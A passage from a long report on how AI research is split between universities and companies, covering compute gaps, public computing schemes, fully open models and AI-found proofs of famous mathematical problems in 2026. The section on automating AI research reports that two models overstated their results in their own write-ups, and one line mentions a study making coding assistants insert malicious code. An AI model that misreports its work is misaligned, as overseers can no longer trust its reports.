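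The companies argue that they publish data nobody else has, at a time when governments need to act quickly. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, who is on leave from Duke University, says publishing quickly helps officials and business leaders while decisions are still open. Jack Clark of Anthropic says the company's research produces better data for the world even when the results reflect badly on AI.

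Access to company data helps researchers study how people use AI, but it helps less in working out who will lose their job. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, pointed out that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT do not show whether the employer is about to replace that worker with an AI agent. To find that out, researchers have to watch how companies reorganise their work, and a university economist can do this at least as well as one at an AI company.

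The prospect of a job can also influence people who never take one. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said that most people on his former floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic. Such people might avoid projects that would annoy a possible employer, and studies of job changes would not detect this effect. Casper has promised never to work for a big technology company, but he would accept money from AI companies through a third party because federal science funding has become uncertain.

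Professors can also have ties to a company without taking a job there. In October 2026 the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises it on risks. He remains on the faculty and on a committee that deals with generative AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, Harvard had announced that he was stepping down as adviser on the subject to its arts and sciences faculty, a role in which he had helped staff get access to Anthropic's Claude. An outside scientist may do more good with some power over the company than as another critic, but anyone who relies on his advice about AI companies now has to take the connection into account.

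A few people have left industry. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Some feared that the technology would escape human control, and some thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. Former employees have also set up independent auditing groups, such as AVERI. Unlike most academics, these people know how the companies work, but they mostly seem to join or found non-profit groups rather than return to teaching. Some may also be less free to speak, because companies have sometimes let departing staff keep shares they had already earned only if they promised not to criticise the company.

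## Public computers and openly built models

Many researchers who leave universities say they lacked the computing power for the work they wanted to do. Governments have responded by buying computers for academics. These public machines are far too small to train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), but they are large enough for much of the research that universities do well. A few universities and non-profits have also trained fully open models, which come with their training data and code as well as their weights.

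### The size of the gap

In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer was the US government's Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 27,648 Nvidia chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025 the most powerful was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and more than 50 times Summit's performance, and its hardware was worth about $7 billion.

Using public data on about 500 machines, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. At those rates, the ratio of company to public performance doubles about every two years. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

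The gap has probably grown faster since then. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which had the computing power of 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 chips. El Capitan is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, 3% as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because Epoch AI counts all the buildings on a site, even if they can't work together as one computer. But companies also own the next four largest sites, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

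Companies owned about 40% of the AI computing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' data in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and governments are more open about their machines than companies are, so the true company share is probably higher. Another Epoch AI dataset shows Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owning 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The gap in what researchers can use is smaller than the gap in ownership, because companies need much of their capacity to answer customers' requests and universities can rent some of the rest.

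Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed examined about 171,000 papers from 57 computer science conferences in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). After deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities increased their share of AI papers, while the share from universities ranked below 200 fell. Companies also collaborated mainly with the top universities. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the shift to unequal access to compute, but top universities also had more of the few people who understood deep learning, and the two advantages are hard to separate. In 2023, they and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that the average industry model of 2021 was 29 times as large as the average academic one.

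In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found that academic laboratories' share of the most compute-intensive models fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to 10% in the early 2020s. They also examined the hardware described in 2,333 papers from a leading 2021 conference. Teams with an industry author reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did, and around 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics.

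The same study compared 25 research topics between 2012 and 2021. In topics whose abstracts increasingly mentioned terms such as GPUs and "large-scale" training, the share of papers by purely academic teams tended to fall. This is weaker evidence that academics were shut out, because some of the decline reflects collaboration. A paper that a professor writes with someone at Google does not count as the work of a purely academic team.

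### Is compute what holds researchers back?

Most American AI researchers surveyed by a Georgetown University team in mid-2022 said they needed people more than chips. The survey, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who finished it worked at universities and 29% in industry.

| Question | People | Compute | Data |
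|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if their budget doubled | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

They had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. About 43% had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years. Academics spent less money on compute than industry researchers, but reported using chips for about as many hours. They were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were no more worried about the next ten years. Academics who already used a lot of compute were the most worried.

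The survey has limits. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on the contact lists responded, and those with strong feelings about compute may have been more or less likely than others to respond. It counted an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one. It also took place a few months before ChatGPT's release, when far fewer academics worked on large language models.

A deeper problem is that researchers choose projects that fit the compute they have. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked" and thought there were several lifetimes' worth of them. Someone who has adapted like this will truthfully report few problems with compute, even if more compute would have led them to a different subject.

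*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46. Papers on these models rose from 2% to 35% of everything the conferences accepted, while the typical number of GPUs per paper hardly changed.

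Academics led 4,851 of the papers and industry researchers led 1,425, and the study found no strong link between a team's sector and its hardware. But only about 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the only stage for which papers reported significantly more GPUs. Most of the others studied how to adapt or run existing models, most often Meta's open-weight Llama. Academics can therefore publish a great deal with four GPUs if a company has already paid for the pre-training.

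Institutions with more computing power also had more citations per paper. This does not show that computing power makes papers better, since rich institutions also attract well-known researchers. The hardware figures are also incomplete. Only 17% of papers gave the number of GPUs used, and where the team could compare a paper with its author's survey answer, 46% of authors had used more than they had reported. Many had not counted experiments left out of the final version.

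Canadian figures measure unmet demand more directly. In 2025 the country's national research computing service met 84% of requests for ordinary computing but only 31% of requests for GPU time (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025). Applicants who expect a cut may ask for more than they need, which would make the shortage look worse than it is. They have less reason to do this for ordinary computing, but exaggeration would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference.

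The evidence suggests that lack of compute changes what academics study much more than how much they publish. It severely limits the minority who want to train large models themselves.

### What governments provide

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) uses "public compute" to mean schemes in which a government pays for particular groups to use computing power. The main American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) started as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers submit a proposal of up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. Applicants should get a decision within three months. They must use the resources within a year and make their results openly available.

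CSET, a Georgetown research centre, estimated that the pilot's first computers were together equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Summit supplied 87.5% of that capacity, and the government planned to retire it that October. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the federally supported machines available in January 2026, which had 1,360 chips of the H100 generation and many older ones. The table compares these machines with some of the largest public ones elsewhere.

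| Machine or programme | Modern AI chips, or H100 equivalents | Relative to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's federal machines, United States | 1,360 | 0.1% |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 | 0.4% |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 0.7% |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 1.6% |
| El Capitan, United States | About 44,000 | 3% |
| Colossus 2, private | 1,475,000 | 100% |

AI researchers share all these public machines with other users. El Capitan, for example, mainly serves the American nuclear weapons programme.

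Companies also donate to NAIRR. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had promised one million hours on H100s. This is a generous gift for university groups, but Colossus 2 could supply as much in 41 minutes. Donations are less dependable than public machines. By January 2026, the offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google's cloud services were "on pause". Meanwhile, NSF has paid for new chips at the University of Illinois, where two systems now give NAIRR projects 2.6 million A100-equivalent hours a year, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. That equals about 300 of these older Nvidia chips running continuously.

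In September 2026 NSF gave the supercomputer centres in San Diego and Texas $35 million over five years to turn the pilot into a permanent service. They will run a single website for applications, train users and coordinate the suppliers, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The pilot had by then served about 900 research teams and educators. The centres cannot spend the money on computers (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). Gelles and colleagues note that proposals for a full NAIRR had called for $2.25 billion.

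A single allocation shows what the scheme can and cannot do. The protein designer David Baker received 5,000 hours on a Texas system called Lonestar, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. Suppose each hour covered a node with three A100s running at full speed:

3 chips × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 3,600 seconds × 5,000 hours ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations

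CSET's estimates imply that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. All the compute that the NAIRR pilot had allocated by mid-2024 came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 15% of that. Training runs have grown much larger since GPT-4.

Yet Baker's allocation is large for research on methods. Even at 40% of full speed, 5,000 hours would have been enough for any innovation in the half of Barnett's list that needed the least compute, although some needed hundreds of chips at once for a short time.

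European governments have spent less on AI than the American government but have put much of it into large computers. European public contracts for AI totaled about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom, according to Stanford HAI. British spending is rising quickly, with $454 million committed in 2024. The European Union also plans to work with private investors to build several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

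China's central government has backed computing centres across the country. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites an official total of 788 exaflops in June 2025, equivalent to roughly 800,000 H100s. This total does not measure how much computing academics can use. Besiroglu and colleagues thought Chinese state-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave researchers unrivalled support for training large models. But individual Chinese sites are still much smaller than the biggest American ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the size of Colossus 2.

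### Models built in the open

Open weights let researchers study and adapt a model, but do not show what it learned from. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer even disclose how much data they used or how long training took, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Three groups outside the large companies have trained language models and published everything:

- **OLMo** comes from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up.
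- **Marin** is a Stanford-led project that announces its experiments publicly before running them and records the results as they come in.
- **Apertus** comes from Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre, which trained it on Alps.

The next table estimates compute at six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Relative to GPT-4 |
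|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| Marin 32B | October 2025 | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 6% |

Ai2 estimated that training its largest OLMo 3 reasoning model cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per H100-hour. Training Apertus took about six million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at the same price. Neither figure includes salaries or most of the earlier experiments. Apertus used about twice as much compute as the whole NAIRR pilot had allocated by mid-2024. Switzerland could train it because it let one project use up to 4,096 chips at once, whereas NAIRR divides its much smaller capacity among hundreds of teams.

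The three groups' models came close to companies' open-weight models of similar size, though usually some months later. In its developers' tests of general language understanding, Apertus 70B matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was then 14 months old, and scored about two points below a model from Alibaba. An earlier Marin model with 8 billion parameters beat Meta's equivalent on 14 of 19 standard tests. OLMo 3 nearly matched Alibaba's Qwen3 32B in mathematics after training on about a sixth as much text. All three groups' models were well behind the best closed models of 2025, and the leading models of 2026 are much further ahead.

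Openly built models are valuable to science mainly because they allow experiments that open weights alone do not. For instance, if a model answers a test question correctly, it may have reasoned its way to the answer or seen the question in training. A researcher can search OLMo's training text to find out. Ai2 offers a tool that matches phrases in the model's answers to the training documents that contain them.

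Open data also allow researchers to study memorisation. The Apertus team tried to prevent its model from repeating long passages word for word by leaving some tokens out of the calculation of its errors during training. Others can check whether this worked because they can see how often a passage occurs in the training text. With Llama, they would have to guess how often a passage appeared in its training text, if at all.

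Researchers can also go back to a saved copy of a model from partway through training, change one thing and continue. This lets them run a controlled experiment to test, for example, whether more computer code in the data improves reasoning.

Public records of failures are useful too. Marin's show sudden jumps in the 32-billion-parameter model's error during training, and how the team stopped them by changing the network's design partway through. Companies surely have many such records, but when they keep them private, other groups have to make the same mistakes to learn from them.

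These projects still depend on companies. Google lent Marin its chips. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia promised Ai2 and its university partners $152 million to build open models for science, slightly more than half of it from Nvidia. Nvidia has an obvious interest in helping more people train models. Google's interest is less clear, and the company could withdraw its support at any time.

### Should public money chase the frontier?

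Some people want governments to help academics train models close to the frontier. Governments could pay for a large training run as they do for a large telescope. Jack Clark of Anthropic told a congressional hearing that NAIRR should reserve part of its resources for a small number of "big-ticket projects" each year, AIP reported. The argument for this is that some abilities and dangers appear only in very large models. If only companies can train such models, outsiders have to rely on what those companies choose to reveal. Training them at universities would also teach students skills they can now learn only at a company.

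Cost is the main objection to building a public frontier model. Pilz and colleagues project that, if current trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost $200 billion. The US government's AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024 came to $20.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025. A government could close this gap only by making AI one of its largest expenses. Unlike a telescope, which can remain useful for decades, the public model would probably be out of date soon after its release, because a frontier model seldom leads for more than a few months.

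Such a project would also duplicate work companies are eager to do. In the model of Aghion and his co-authors, public money is most useful for research companies would turn down, and a frontier model is the last stage before a product. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend using public compute to examine how large models work, make them safer, build models for neglected diseases and languages, and try unlikely ideas. NAIRR already supports some of this. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers study the internal calculations of large models and a project in Louisiana that found ways to make AI coding assistants insert malicious code.

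The 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations that NAIRR had allocated by mid-2024 would be enough for half of Apertus's training run, two or three models the size of OLMo 3, or 3,200 experiments of 10²¹ operations each. Judging by Barnett's list, the small experiments would produce far more new methods. But many small experiments start from a model that a company has trained and released, so researchers would need a replacement if Meta and Alibaba stopped releasing weights.

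Public compute is therefore probably best used for many small projects, with enough set aside to train a fully open model of moderate size every year or so. At the prices Ai2 reports, each model would cost a few million dollars in chip time, plus several times as much for staff and trial runs. Countries that worry about losing access to foreign companies' models may have good reasons to spend much more, but those reasons have little to do with the pace of research.

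Governments may also be spending too little on data. Of the national AI projects that CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks, 59% build or provide computing infrastructure, 32% develop models, and 9% collect or share data. The researchers in the Georgetown survey said lack of data had stopped their projects more often than lack of compute, and both AlexNet and AlphaFold depended on datasets that universities and public funders had built. Data also last longer than chips. Summit was due for retirement about six years after it opened, while the Protein Data Bank has been growing since 1971.

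## AI systems that do research: mathematics and machine learning in 2026

In 2026, AI models solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. A company that owns such a model can run thousands of copies on a problem overnight, without hiring or training anyone. The models used methods developed by university mathematicians, who now also do much of the checking and explaining of the results. In AI research, models already do much of the work, but they have done badly on tests that required new ideas.

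### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

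On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a fluid that starts at rest can blow up under a smooth outside force. This is one of the answers the official problem allows. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second Millennium problem to be solved.

Blowup is easy to arrange if the force can be anything. Take any incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite at some moment, and rearrange the equation to find the force it needs:

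f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Usually f becomes infinite too, which means pushing the fluid infinitely hard. The difficulty is finding a flow in which the terms on the right become enormous but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape as it shrinks.

The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build such flows from an infinite sequence of layers. Terence Tao (2026) explains that each layer adds small, rapidly varying ripples to the flow. The slower motion amplifies these ripples exponentially until they dominate, and the next layer repeats the process on a finer scale. By 2023 they had used this method to produce a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. But the force needed for all the layers together was rough, and the prize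 problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI and a competing team both relied heavily on this work.

OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It ran groups of AI agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents were copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had found a blowup in the Euler equations without outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas from one group to another.

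About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. Translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, took another 17 hours. The agents had written about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, an average of 13 million each, or more than 100 books' worth per agent. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. That is in the same range as the $7 million a year that the US National Science Foundation is paying to run its national AI research service.

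### The dispute over Buckmaster's work

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released a proof of their own, showing that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They had worked together privately, and Buckmaster paid for his AI tools from his research funds. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, into which they put all their drafts. After most of a year of slow progress, they reached the Euler result on 15 August and checked it in Lean a week later. They had hoped to spend several more weeks making the proof readable, but released it early because word had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of their papers "can only be described as AI slop".

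Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on his Codex sessions, and got no answer. He was suspicious because OpenAI's proof, like his, used a smooth force, an approach almost nobody else he knew was taking. He also says OpenAI first told him that its model had received only the problem statement, and that the team's much larger role emerged only as they talked. He has not accused the company of using his data.

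OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says that the two proofs differ significantly, and acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve Euler with a force. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports OpenAI's position that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August, so if OpenAI is right, its model could have learned only from earlier drafts.

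The choice of route is weak evidence of copying. OpenAI had assigned agents to all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the Spanish papers themselves. The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium problem was false, but it clearly helped OpenAI decide when to try. Nobody outside the company can settle the question about training, because the training data are private.

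Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished work. A university mathematician who does so is showing drafts to a possible competitor. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, signed an open letter accusing the AI laboratories of putting speed ahead of checking, credit and passing on understanding.

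### Navier–Stokes without a force

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes their approach as one experts had thought might work. The approach uses a flow that repeatedly turns into a smaller, faster copy of itself.

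Suppose that in one second a flow becomes a copy half as wide and twice as fast. Under the Navier–Stokes equations, that copy takes a quarter of a second to do the same. Infinitely many rounds therefore take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, and the speed grows without limit as that time approaches. The energy stays finite because each copy has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, and so half the total energy. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a computer to build a flow that behaves approximately like this, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

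They used AI heavily and checked the proof in Lean. Tao thought the general strategy was clear but the paper still needed work to become a properly written proof. They and Matei Coiculescu had also written a human-readable proof for the Euler equations without a force, ten weeks after their hurried September release.

Alpöge also used an internal Anthropic model to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original Riemann hypothesis about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is enormous and exists only as Lean code. A computer can confirm that it is correct, but mathematicians still have to work out the argument from the code. Tao expected this to take some time and thought that being able to ask Alpöge would help.

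### Yang–Mills and the missing credit

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have long used it, but nobody had proved that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On 26 October, OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that it is, which settles half of another Millennium problem. The other half, whether the lightest particle in the theory must have a mass above zero, was still open in late November.

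OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to make sense of them. Five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, did this for the Yang–Mills proof. Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) reports that the proof ran to 1,147 pages and that mathematicians pressed the committee to release it.

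Lean had already checked each step, so the committee had to find out whether the definitions in the code matched the ones that physicists and mathematicians use. Its fourth statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that the theorem OpenAI offered as a test was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. (In the same way, a valid proof that a number is even does not show that it is divisible by four.) The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

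The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the proof relies on. If a company's model uses a method and nobody credits its inventor, the inventor loses citations, which academic careers depend on, and has less reason to publish the next method.

Even a careful company may struggle to credit ideas properly, because a model trained on a huge number of papers may be unable to trace an idea to its source. Experts can sometimes recognise the source themselves. After OpenAI released hundreds of other proofs in October, the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised an unusual technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. "I am stunned," he wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

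### A university team with a public model

The minimum spanning tree algorithm came about differently. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables between towns. A classic method sorts the links by cost and accepts them in order, skipping any that would close a loop. With a million links, sorting alone takes roughly 20 million comparisons, and the number per link grows with the size of the network. A linear-time algorithm needs about the same number of steps per link however large the network is. In 1995 three researchers found one that relies on random choices, but nobody could prove that an algorithm without randomness could do as well.

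On 23 November 2026, the university researchers Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which any customer can use, had produced the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three researchers checked the ideas, simplified them and explained them clearly. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, cited the algorithm the same month.

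| | Navier–Stokes with force | Navier–Stokes without force | Yang–Mills existence | Minimum spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | OpenAI, from the Clay list | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI, from the Clay list | Three university researchers |
| Who supplied earlier methods | Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and others | Earlier researchers on self-similar flows | Earlier researchers, without proper credit | Earlier researchers on algorithms |
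| Who paid for compute | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear, but the model was on public sale |
| Who found the proof | OpenAI's unreleased model, with staff guiding it | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with heavy use of AI | OpenAI's model | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Who checked it | Lean | Lean | Lean and five physicists | The three researchers |
| Who explained it | OpenAI, in a first write-up | Buckmaster and Alpöge, still in progress | The physicists, still in progress | The three researchers |

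Khanna and his co-authors took responsibility for the whole result, so readers received a finished paper and knew whom to ask about it. They were also open about the model's part, but that does not show whose earlier ideas the model had combined. University teams that use AI can therefore have the same problem with credit as OpenAI.

### How many problems fell

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so the models are not just good at finding exceptions. The ranking measures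 attention rather than importance. It does at least use a list that no AI company drew up, and one on which companies cannot leave out their failures.

OpenAI's largest single contribution to mathematics came on 6 October, when it released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given a model. It described 63% of the 372 as fully solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost the same, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which many university groups could afford. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so others can learn little about how to get such results.

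The release leaves mathematicians with 722 papers to check, about 45% of which include Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. For each paper with Lean code, someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, as the physicists did for Yang–Mills. The papers without Lean code need a full check, and OpenAI has already withdrawn three of them because of a sign error.

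Relying on AI to solve a problem may also waste some of its value. Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. A result about blowup has little direct use in weather forecasting, for example, so its main benefit is what mathematicians learn while working on it. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

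In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) disagreed with the group but also wanted to keep human understanding at the centre of research. He expected that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could do many new things with them. The readable Euler proof suggests that experts can sometimes absorb an AI's ideas within months. But the experts who wrote it had chosen the problem and worked on it for a year, and few of the October problems will have people so well prepared to work on them.

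### Can models do AI research?

Mathematics suits AI models unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof with little compute. Testing a new training method takes compute because researchers have to train models with it. They also have to judge which results matter.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models. If Claude's share took no human time, and staff spent the time saved on the remaining work, the company would get about 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as much done. The real gain is probably smaller because people still supervise Claude, although AI also helps with work it does not lead. The steep rise since February is more informative than the exact share, provided the models rated both months the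 same way.

Independent tests show weaker results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's use of models as raters. Two newer models did better but did not match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

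Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had studied the questions judged the results and rejected both.

These tests cover only three problems, and companies have released stronger models since. The results are still compatible with Anthropic's estimate, because much of a laboratory's research consists of running experiments, fixing code and improving known methods. A model can lead a quarter of that work without being able to invent something like the Transformer. If models continue to lack that ability, people with good ideas will stay valuable, and those with enough computing power to have agents test their ideas will gain the most.

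### Early access and public models

Companies can use their best models before anyone else. OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes proof with a model still in training, which it described as "significantly more capable" than its best public one. Alpöge could use an internal model in his work on the Riemann hypothesis because he works at Anthropic. A lead of a few months is decisive when many people are trying to solve the same problem, because only the first solution earns much credit. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems before mathematicians elsewhere had a comparable model, and some of those mathematicians will have spent years on a problem that OpenAI solved first.

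The companies' lead matters less for questions that no company is trying to answer. Khanna and his co-authors solved a problem that had been open for decades with a model anyone could pay to use. Buckmaster and Alpöge got as far as the Euler equations with a smooth force, using extensive expert knowledge and several companies' models, including OpenAI's public ones. A small mathematics department with no specialist in some area can now get help that used to require hiring one. In mathematics, public models probably spread research ability to universities, although the most famous results go to companies.

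AI research is more likely to become unequal. A university can rent the same public model as everyone else, but an agent that proposes 100 training experiments is of little use to a group that can afford only five, while a large company can often run them all.

Researchers who do not want to show a company their unpublished ideas can also run an open-weight model on their university's machines or on a publicly funded computer. Those models are some months behind the best closed ones, so keeping drafts private would mean using a less capable assistant.

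## Does the division speed progress up or slow it down?

Papers by company researchers get more citations than papers by academics, and companies have paid for most of the recent growth in compute. Academic papers combine ideas in more unusual ways and cover a wider range of subjects. It is much harder to tell how fast AI would have advanced if the work had been divided differently.

### The cases side by side

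The table compares seven of the cases. The delay is the time from an early version of the idea to its wide use or, for AlphaGo and Navier–Stokes, to the result itself.

| Case | Origin of the idea | Public inputs | Private inputs | Delay | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | Universities, Bell Labs | Canadian grants, ImageNet | Gaming graphics cards, later Google's computers | 26 years (1986–2012) | Method, code, data |
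| AlphaGo | Universities | Tree search, researchers' training | Salaries for a team of 20, about 1,450 card-days | 10 years (2006–2016) | Method |
| AlphaFold 2 | Universities, then DeepMind | Protein Data Bank, blind contest | Engineers, many trial runs | About 11 years (2010–2021) | Method, code to run it, predictions |
| Transformer | Montreal (attention), then Google | Research on attention | Google's team and chips | 3 years to the design (2014–2017), then almost none | Method |
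| Direct preference optimisation | Stanford | University research | Earlier method from OpenAI and DeepMind | About a year (2023–2024) | Method |
| Image generators | Stanford, Berkeley | American and German grants | Chips from Google and Stability AI | 7 years (2015–2022) | Method, code, some weights |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Spanish mathematicians | Their earlier proofs | OpenAI's model, several million dollars of compute | 3 years (2023–2026) | Proof, but not the model |

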